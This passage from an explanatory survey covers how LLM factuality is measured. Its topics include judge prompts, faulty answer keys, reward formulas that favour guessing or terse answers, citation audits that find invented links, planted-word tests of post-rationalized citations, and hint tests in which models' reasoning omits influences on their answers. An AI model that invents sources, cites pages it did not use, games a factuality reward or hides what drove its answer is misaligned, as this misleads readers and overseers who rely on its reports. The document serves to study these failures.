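| Claude Opus 4.7, truth prompt | 24 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Strict entailment | 138 | 2 | 0.05 |

Cohen's kappa measures how often two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

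κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers the two raters agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each flags answers. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotator on 156 of the 300 answers, or 52%. But it flagged 99% of the answers and the annotator flagged 51%, so they would agree on 0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49, or about 51%, by chance. Kappa is only 0.02. With the truth prompt, they agreed on 81% of the answers against 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.62. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on the answers they both labelled.

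Switching GPT-5.4 to the truth prompt also raised kappa on the other two models' answers, from 0.31 to 0.78 and from 0.24 to 0.77. Across all 900 answers, the number it wrongly flagged fell from 381 to 76. But the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47, so switching has a drawback for a developer who cares mainly about catching every false claim.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, wrongly flagging 84 answers with the support prompt and 54 with the truth prompt. The support prompt included an instruction to flag unsupported claims, and GPT-5.4 may have followed it more literally than Claude did. GPT-5.4's 144 errors count as errors only if the aim is to measure truth. Valjakka and colleagues didn't collect human labels for support, so we can't tell from their data which judge would have done better by that standard.

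The researchers also checked whether the truth prompt worked better only because it was longer and written as a series of yes-or-no questions. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a short version of the truth prompt had a kappa of 0.71 and the full version 0.74. The support prompt's kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.31 when they rewrote it in the longer format. The standard in the prompt mattered much more than the format. Weaker judges could still fail with the truth prompt. Llama-3-8B, for example, missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinations.

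The entailment model in the table estimated whether the whole answer followed from the key. It wrongly flagged about 94% of the answers the annotator had accepted. Many correct answers are likely to fail this test, because a key with only one name can't entail a paragraph.

#### Removing the extra detail

To test whether extra detail caused the wrong flags, the researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core answer without rewording it. For example, it reduced a long answer about parrots, primates and vocal cords to the statement that no animal can speak as well as the average person. People checked the edits without seeing the key and threw out two.

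GPT-5-mini then judged both versions of the remaining 138 answers with the support prompt. It wrongly flagged 52.9% of the originals but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted after shortening, and four went from accepted to flagged. Extra detail was therefore a major cause of the wrong flags, but not the only one, since some shortened answers were still wrongly flagged.

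These figures come from short English keys and three fairly small answering models. More than a quarter of the answers were cut off by a length limit, and judges agreed less with the annotator on those. The main results also depend on one person's labels, and the researchers didn't record how often the annotators had to look beyond the key.

Even so, the results are a reason to reread earlier work. Valjakka and colleagues point out that many papers on detecting hallucinations labeled answers "correct" based on how closely they matched a reference answer. A detector that does well on such labels may be good at predicting which answers differ from the reference, which is not quite the same as predicting which are false.

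### When the answer key is wrong

Changing the prompt doesn't help if the key is wrong. If the key for the bridge question wrongly gives 1932, even y_fact labels "1931" a hallucination, because it flags anything the key contradicts. Agreement between two question writers offers limited protection, since the websites they consulted may have copied the date from the same leaflet.

Wei and colleagues estimated how often SimpleQA's answer key was wrong by having a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers wrong. When the researchers reviewed them, they found that 15 were the judge's mistakes and 13 were the third person's, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions or the key, so the researchers estimated the error rate at about 3%.

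Some questions were ambiguous, and some had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a model could give a correct year and still be marked wrong. Reputable sources disagreed on other questions. For instance, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

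Haas and colleagues found more problems. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They then dropped about 12% of these, 101 because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources and 44 because their numerical answers failed a comparison with other sources. Their figure may be higher partly because of how they chose the questions. When choosing among similar questions, they favoured those that leading models had all got wrong, and models are likely to be marked wrong on a question with a faulty answer key.

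They also changed how the judge handled numbers. The original prompt required an answer to match the key to the last significant figure. The key gives 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, so the judge marked an answer of 2,111,532 incorrect, though it was only 46 fewer. The new key allows a margin of about 5% either way for very large numbers and 1% for medium ones, but still requires an exact match for small counts.

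Dropping the faulty questions and adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F from 54.0% to 58.4%, with no change to the model. The published score is lower, at 55.6%, because Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, to keep the test hard. The ranges also allow some inexact answers. The key gives 105 kilometres for the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, for example, but 103 is now accepted too.

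If 3% of the answers in a reference key were false, a model that always gave the true answer would score 97%, while a model that had memorised the key's sources, errors included, would score 100%. Errors at this rate would hardly affect a comparison between models scoring 55% and 72%, but they could reverse the order of two models with scores near 100%.

### Using the score as a training reward

O'Connor's slides also mention using factuality scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A false entry in the answer key then lowers the score of a correct answer and also trains the model towards the false one.

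The reward formula can also discourage useful claims. If the reward is the share of claims that the reference supports, as in FActScore, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of support is above the average for the claims already in the answer. If that average is 90%, adding a useful claim with an 80% chance lowers the expected reward. The safest strategy is to make only one obvious claim. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore can favour models that write less or decline to answer more often, and they give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen.

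F1@K discourages very short answers but can reward doubtful claims. As long as S is no more than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

Suppose K is 64 and an answer has 40 claims, of which 36 are supported. Its score is 72/104, or 69%. If the model adds 20 claims that each have a 40% chance of being supported, we expect 44 of the 60 claims to be supported, which gives a score of 88/124, or 71%. The score rises even though precision falls from 90% to 73%. In general, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score.

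SimpleQA's F has the same form, with correct answers in place of S, attempted questions in place of n and the total number of questions in place of K. If a model's F is 40%, any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right therefore raises it on average. Wei and colleagues recognise that F can reward guessing, and suggest a different score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above p / (1 + p), which is 90% when p is 9.

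A judge with the wrong standard would create another incentive. A model trained to avoid GPT-5.4's flags under the support prompt would do best to give only the few words in the answer key, even when a reader would welcome more.

Thulke and colleagues show that a model can be trained to make better-supported claims without losing detail. They used support scores to choose training examples, rather than using reinforcement learning. In one part of ClimateGPT's training data, the passages supplied with non-experts' answers to open-ended questions supported only 43% of the answers' claims. This may have taught the model to go beyond its passages. When the researchers retrained the model without the group of examples that included these answers, the retrieved passages supported 57% of its claims, up from 30%. A second checker, which judged whole answers, rated 34% of them fully supported, up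 from 6%.

The share of claims with support in the whole climate collection, their measure of truth, rose from 61% to 69%. The average answer shrank from 21.1 claims to 19.2, but the number of supported claims stayed at about 13. The researchers caution that they hadn't systematically tested their main checker against human judgments on this task. When the model answered without any passages, the share of supported claims fell from 59% to 57%. The retraining seems to have improved the model's use of the documents it was given, without adding to its stored knowledge.

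## Citations: does the source support the claim, and did the model use it?

An evaluator chooses the reference when checking a claim against Wikipedia or an answer key, whereas a model chooses the pages it cites. A reader who follows the link can see whether the page supports the claim, but may still not know whether the page is accurate or whether the model got the claim from it.

### What holds "according to" the source

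*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a test of support that annotators can apply, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system must provide a statement, s, and the specific passages it offers as evidence, P. The statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree, with the level of confidence the evaluator requires, that "According to P, s".

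The test only works on a complete statement. In one example, a user learns that George Harrison's first solo album came out in November 1968 and asks how old he was at the time. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence on its own, so the annotator first uses the conversation to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A paragraph that gives his date of birth and the album's release date then supports the statement, although the annotator has to do the subtraction. The annotator also needs to know when a statement was made, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

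Whether a passage supports a claim can depend on what the listener already knows. If a passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, it supports the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for someone who knows that those films make up the trilogy. Ding and colleagues would probably call that claim Out-Dependent.

Rashkin and colleagues chose not to judge whether statements are true. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures, which an evaluator can use alongside AIS. This is sensible, because an annotator can compare a sentence with the bridge leaflet without knowing any local history. But someone still has to check the sources, because a model can get a high AIS score even if every page it cites is wrong.

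### Citation precision and recall

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the listener with an entailment model. In its benchmark, ALCE, a system answers questions from a collection of 100-word passages and cites up to three passages for each sentence. ALCE then calculates two scores.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

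*Citation precision* is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0, or if the citation is irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still support the sentence without it. In symbols, where φ is 1 if the first text entails the second and 0 if it doesn't, C is the set of passages cited for sentence s, and c is one of them, c is irrelevant when

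φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

Suppose passage A dates the bridge to 1931, passage B dates the town's first tram to 1935, and passage C is a ferry timetable. A model writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| It is older than the town's trams. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 1, B: 1, C: 0 |
| The mayor cut the ribbon. | A | 0 | A: 0 |
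| It is the longest bridge in the county. | None | 0 | No citations |

Recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and precision is 3/5, or 0.6. For the second sentence, neither A nor B is enough alone, but removing either leaves the sentence unsupported, so both count as relevant. The timetable adds no support. If two passages both gave 1931, the model could cite both for the first sentence without lowering precision. Gao and colleagues allow this because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

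The automatic scores matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The precision rule handles partial support badly. If a passage supports half a sentence and nothing supports the other half, the citation to that passage scores 0, the same as a citation to an irrelevant passage.

ALCE measures correctness separately from citation quality, and one can improve without the other. On ambiguous factual questions that each have several short answers, ChatGPT's responses included 40.4% of the expected answers and had a citation recall of 73.6%. Gao and colleagues then had it write four responses to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. Citation recall rose to 84.8%, but the share of expected answers barely changed, at 40.2%.

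They also had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used a search tool to attach the closest passage to each sentence, so the citations were post-rationalizations by design. The responses still included 38.3% of the expected answers, but citation recall was only 26.7%. A reader would have received almost as many right answers but had far less chance of confirming them from the citations.

### A genuine quotation for a false answer

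*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software forces the model to copy the quotation exactly. When the researchers asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Human raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but it wasn't true. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, the model answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

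A strict annotator could object that the Red Bull page supports only a claim about a slogan. The raters were also told not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, so this study's definition of "supported" included some checking for truth. The leaflet is a cleaner example because it gives 1932 as fact. An answer of "1932" that cites it would have perfect citation precision and recall but would still be wrong.

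Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, against lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found 22.4% true. So at least 36.9% of the answers were supported and plausible but not true, which is more than three-fifths of those the raters had accepted. The gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary questions, since the researchers chose this test to be difficult.

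Requiring a quotation was part of the problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model has nothing to quote in support of that answer. GopherCite did correctly answer a question about the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, which has been written about widely, and it found an article debunking the myth.

### Auditing search engines and research agents

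An audit of a deployed system can look for at least three faults: the cited page doesn't exist, the page doesn't support the claim, or the claim is false. These can occur separately. For example, a model can give the right date for a bridge but cite an archive page with an invented address.

#### Missing support

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems and collected their answers, links and citations. Some of the systems were search engines that write an answer, and others were *deep research agents*, which search repeatedly and produce a long report. An LLM judge compared each statement with each listed source, about 80,000 comparisons in all. These are the results for the deep research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search in August 2025:

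| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supported (%) | Citations whose source supported the statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5 | 58.0 |

The first column counts support from any source the system listed, even one it didn't cite for that statement. The second covers only the citations. A system can therefore score well on the second while most of its statements lack support, as YouChat did.

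These figures are somewhat uncertain. The judge's verdicts correlated with human labels at only 0.62 on 100 comparisons. The auditors couldn't read about 15% of the pages because of paywalls or errors, and a statement whose only source was one of those pages would presumably count as unsupported. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, so 58% accuracy implies three or four accurate citations. But the judge considered only about seven of the statements relevant, and if sources supported just 2.5% of those, the average answer had less than one supported relevant statement. Both figures could be right if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge considered irrelevant, or if the answers were very uneven. GPT-5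 deep research had a low rate of unsupported statements, so a high rate isn't inevitable.

#### Nonexistent pages

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked only whether links work. If a link was dead, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't, so "hallucinated" here means the page probably never existed.

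Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% led to pages with no archived copy, which had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rate of such links, 13.3%. It gave 113 links per question, so its average report contained about 15 of them. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, and 3.5% were apparently invented. About two-thirds of its dead links were to real pages that had since disappeared, which suggests that it had found them in a search.

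Rao and colleagues regard their rates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the rates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

A larger test covered 168,021 links in answers to experts' questions from 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include both invented and stale links. A patient can't use a dead link to check medical advice, but the figures don't measure how often the advice was wrong.

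This fault is fairly easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers. The share of links confirmed as dead fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%, although the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links from each model. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction. The tool also doesn't read the pages, so a working link passes even if the page is unrelated to the claim.

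#### False claims and poor sources

Neither audit measured how many of the claims were false. Measuring that requires a reference outside the system's own citations, as in the fact-checking methods of the previous section.

A citation can also lead to a real page that supports the claim but that few readers would want to rely on. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for AI-generated pages among the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited on politics, health and the environment. It found some, and it also found that all four systems relied heavily on a small number of websites. It left the accuracy of the AI-generated pages for later research, so it doesn't show whether they made the answers worse.

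### Three conditions for a faithful citation

None of these audits shows whether a model used the pages it cited. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for a "faithful" citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. The last condition is close to a causal account of the basing relation.

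Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model used the source to produce the claim and the source supports it. If a model misreads "1931" on the archive page and answers "1913", citing the page would accurately reflect how the model got its answer. But they would not call the citation faithful, because the page doesn't support 1913.

How a system adds its citations affects whether the third condition can hold. Some systems write an answer and then run a separate search for pages to cite. Those citations can't reflect where the answer came from, even if the pages support it well. Other systems have the documents in their input from the start and write the answer and citations together, which makes a faithful citation possible but doesn't guarantee one. GopherCite also had its documents in the input, but its format put the answer before the quotation. Menick and colleagues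 say they did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected why the model gave the answer.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If someone alters the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should change its answer or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should too. Abbas and colleagues used a version of the first test when they swapped facts in retrieved passages. Wallat and colleagues used the second.

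### Planting words in another passage

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. It answered 1,444 questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each. When asked who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then took a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end, and included it in the input. The model gave the same answer but now cited the Nixon passage as well.

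They planted words from the model's answers in three kinds of passage. One was a random passage from a search on another question. Another was a passage that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited. The last was one that it had cited for a different part of the answer:

| Altered passage | Answers tested | Old wording reappeared | Model cited the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
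| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates leave out answers in which the original wording didn't reappear, because those answers had no matching statement whose citations the researchers could compare. As a share of all answers tested, the rates are 9%, 39% and 35%.

The abstract's figure of up to 57% of citations that "lack faithfulness" measures how often planted words attracted a citation. The share of the model's ordinary citations that it post-rationalized could be very different. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and may well have used both passages.

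The researchers also checked whether an altered passage could have led the model to the answer. When they gave the model only that passage, it produced the original statement again in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% for passages it had originally cited. They had expected a figure near zero for the altered passages. The planted words may have worked as a hint, or the model may have answered from memory, so a few of the suspicious citations could reflect real use.

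### What the model would have cited anyway

A test like this needs a comparison with what happens when nobody plants anything. Khan and Bhuyan added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, from September 2026. They define the effect of planting as

Effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The researchers used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that sentence into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the Ledger article was still in its input.

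For their main measure, they added words to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. They didn't need to run the model again to know the comparison rate. Without the extra words, the input is identical to the original, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it would give the original answer and again not cite the passage. The comparison rate is therefore zero apart from a few repeated sentences, and the whole effect comes from the planted words:

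| Question set | Citations that moved to the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and produces longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell which difference lowered the rate, but the variation between sets is a good reason not to quote the rate from one set as a property of a model.

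In another variant, the researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, then counted how often the new answer cited that passage anywhere. On NQ, it did so in 58 of 69 cases, or 84%. This high rate is not evidence that post-rationalization is common, because the researchers chose passages that the original answers cited, so the rate without planting is 69 out of 69. Planting seems to have reduced the rate by 16 percentage points, probably because changing the input sometimes changed the answer.

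When they instead counted only citations on the sentence whose words they had planted, the effect was positive again, ranging from 10.6 to 19.7 points on the four sets. Wallat and colleagues had also looked for the citation on the matching statement, so this correction doesn't show that their 55% figure was wrong.

The two studies' rates still can't be compared directly, so we can't infer from the drop from 57% to 14% whether citations are getting more faithful. Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the old wording didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep a good citation, whereas Qwen could cite only one and had to drop the original to cite the altered passage. The studies also used different models, search methods and lengths of planted text.

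Both results also have a more charitable explanation. Once the researchers add "Carl Weathers" to a passage, it contains part of the answer, so a model told to cite where its words appear might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check by hand how often it was the better explanation. Still, the Nixon passage doesn't support the claim that Weathers played Apollo Creed, so citing it for that claim was a mistake.

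#### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly tested whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They compared a Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, using rewards for answers that matched a reference. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no clear difference from the original model on any of the four question sets. R-Search did slightly worse on all four, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

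This isn't very surprising, because the rewards never depended on whether a citation was right. An agent could cite the television episode for Heath Ledger and still receive the full reward.

The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more. On NQ, a drop that large would halve the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful improvement. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9%, so a 7-point drop was impossible. The researchers also gave the agents fixed passages and didn't let them search as they had in training. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. An effect might still appear when agents choose their own evidence.

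### How a model decides to cite

Tests that change the input can only suggest what happens inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked at the internal calculations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document. At the end of the answer, they measured how likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which would start a citation, rather than a full stop.

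They then used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. If copying one component changes the preference, that component affects the decision to cite. The score is

(patched preference − irrelevant preference) / (relevant preference − irrelevant preference)

Suppose the preference for a citation is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a difference of 6. If copying a component from the first run into the second raises the preference from −2 to 1, the component has restored 3 of those 6 points, so the score is 3/6.

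Citing depended on components in several layers of the model. An early layer seemed to detect that the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Components in the middle layers passed this signal on, and later ones combined it with other signals at the end of the answer. Disrupting one of the middle components removed more than 60% of the model's preference for citing, but no component could produce a citation alone.

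Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", wasn't among the strongest influences on the citation. We might expect that state to be especially important if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. They suggest that citation may depend partly on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. That would help explain why a planted name can lead to a citation.

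They could also control the behaviour. Strengthening the components they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed nine of 13 unwanted ones. However, an adjustment like this could improve a system's citation scores even if its answers still came from memory rather than the document.

This evidence comes from one small model, mostly given one document at a time. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't measure how much the two processes overlap. Larger models, or models trained to cite, may work differently.

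### Who needs to know what the model used

A reader who wants to verify the bridge's opening date needs a page that supports it and a reason to trust that page. A developer who wants to predict a chatbot's future answers also needs to know whether the chatbot used the page it cites. Suppose a council raises the bridge toll from £2 to £3 and updates the page that its chatbot retrieves. If the chatbot was reading the page, its answer should change. If it was answering from memory and attaching the page afterwards, it may still answer £2 while citing a page that lists £3. Both systems would have scored the same on every support check before the update, but the developer could distinguish them by changing the toll in a test copy of the page and asking again.

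Whether the model used the source also matters to readers who don't open the link. They may see the archive's name and assume that the answer has the archive's authority. That assumption is reasonable if the system cites only pages that support its claims, but not if it will cite a page just for having a matching name.

The evidence on how people respond to citations is still indirect. Wallat and colleagues cite research showing that whether an answer has citations can affect how much users trust it, and that even misleading explanations can increase trust, particularly when the result is hard to check. But they say researchers still need to test whether misleading citations have the same effect, and whether it is stronger among vulnerable groups.

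Opening every citation is often impractical. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's deep research reports averaged about 142 statements, with 1.4 citations each, drawn from 18 sources. At five minutes a source, a reader would need an hour and a half to check one report, and more than nine hours to check the Gemini agent's 113 links. The auditors warn that long lists of sources tire users out. A list can also look like evidence of careful research when the answer leaves much of it uncited. Perplexity's agent left more than half of its listed sources uncited, and YouChat left two-thirds uncited.

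Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should leave out the citation when it answers from memory, or name "model memory" as the source. A reader would then know to confirm the answer elsewhere, and a developer would know that updating the documents might not change it. But current scoring discourages this. ALCE gives a true sentence a recall of 0 if it has no citation, and a recall of 1 if a supporting page is attached afterwards.

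## Written reasoning as a record of how the model decided

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. This text should be faithful to the model's own computation. Nobody can read that computation the way they can open a cited page and compare it with a claim, so researchers mostly infer from the model's behaviour whether the reasoning describes it.

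*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against judging a model's written reasoning by how convincing it is. The paper distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing people find it, from its process faithfulness.

Suppose a user asks how old the bridge was in 2000. A model writes "2000 − 1931 = 79" and answers 79. The subtraction is wrong, but if the model took its answer from that line, the reasoning is faithful. Another user asks the same question and adds "I think it's 69". The model takes 69 from the user's message and then writes out the correct subtraction. This reasoning is correct but unfaithful, because the model didn't use it to get the answer, much as a model might attach a citation to a claim it has already written.

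Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced both kinds of reasoning in models small enough to test thoroughly. They trained the models to work out expressions such as 2 × 9 − 19 by first writing 18 − 19 and then the result, which is 96 because they used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. A model could learn to get 96 from the middle step, or to calculate it from the original expression and ignore the middle step, and the text would be the same either way.

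To tell whether a model uses the middle step, someone has to change it, for instance to 20 − 19. A model that uses the step will now answer 1, and a model that skips it will still answer 96. So here only the model with unfaithful reasoning gets the right answer.

The training data determined which habit the models learned. The researchers corrupted some of the middle steps in that data. When they corrupted few enough, the models learned to use the middle steps, but past a certain threshold, the models learned to skip them. With no corruption, either habit would have given perfect answers, but the models still learned to use the middle step. The researchers think this is because a rule with one operation is easier to learn than a rule with two.

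### Planting a hint

With a large model, researchers often test for an influence that they have put there themselves. A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some hints were answers suggested by a supposed authority, and others were patterns in where the right answer appeared. The models followed these hints without mentioning them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave six types of hint to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *LIE TO ME* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced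 it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Those models are now old. Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

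The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, 53.9% of the time, and one other type only 35.5% of the time. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions a misleading hint because it conflicts with the rest of its reasoning, while a helpful hint fits what it was going to write anyway.

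A user who sees only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. That may be too strong, since a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

Hint tests are useful partly because they don't need a correct answer key. About 6.7% of the answers in MMLU, the source of 300 of the questions, are wrong. These errors affect a model's accuracy score, but not whether a hint changed its answer or whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

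However, the measured rates depend on what counts as a mention. If a model writes "The user suggests B, but let me check" and then settles on B, it has mentioned the hint without acknowledging that the hint influenced its answer. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, and so do comparisons with the 2025 figures unless the same judge graded both.

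### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

Other tests leave the question alone and change the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues developed several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Here is how they would apply to a model that has correctly written "2000 − 1931 = 69":

| Test | Reasoning the model gets back | Result if it relies on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "2000 −" | The answer may change |
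| Add a mistake | "2000 − 1931 = 59" | It answers 59 |
| Reword it | "Taking 1931 from 2000 leaves 69" | It still answers 69 |
| Use filler | A row of dots | The answer may change |

Unlike the other tests, the rewording test looks for information in the wording that a human reader wouldn't notice. If rewording the reasoning changes the answer but not the meaning, the original wording may have carried such information.

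Lanham and colleagues found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the evidence of unfaithfulness was stronger for larger models. It also describes more recent work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, applied a version of the first test to newer models, removing the reasoning entirely. Four models each solved 100 grade-school maths problems step by step, then had to give only the number. A model scored 1 on a problem if its two answers differed, which suggests the reasoning made a difference, and 0 if they matched. With one attempt per problem, the average was 0.54 for GPT-5.2, 0.44 for DeepSeek-v3.2, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.26 for Gemini 3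 Flash.

About 73% of the time, Claude gave the same number without writing any steps. That suggests it didn't need the written steps for most of these problems, but it doesn't show that the steps misdescribed what it did. A person who can subtract 1931 from 2000 mentally may still write the subtraction out honestly. On this measure, a model that could solve every problem with or without written steps would score 0, and would look worse than a model that needed to write everything down.

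Another of Mehta's results is a reason for caution about the scores, which measure the share of individual attempts in which the reasoning changed the answer. Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.891 when it made five attempts at each problem. The model writes each attempt separately from the same prompt, so making more attempts shouldn't change the score except by chance. Such a large jump probably comes from the measurement, for instance from how the software extracted the numbers.

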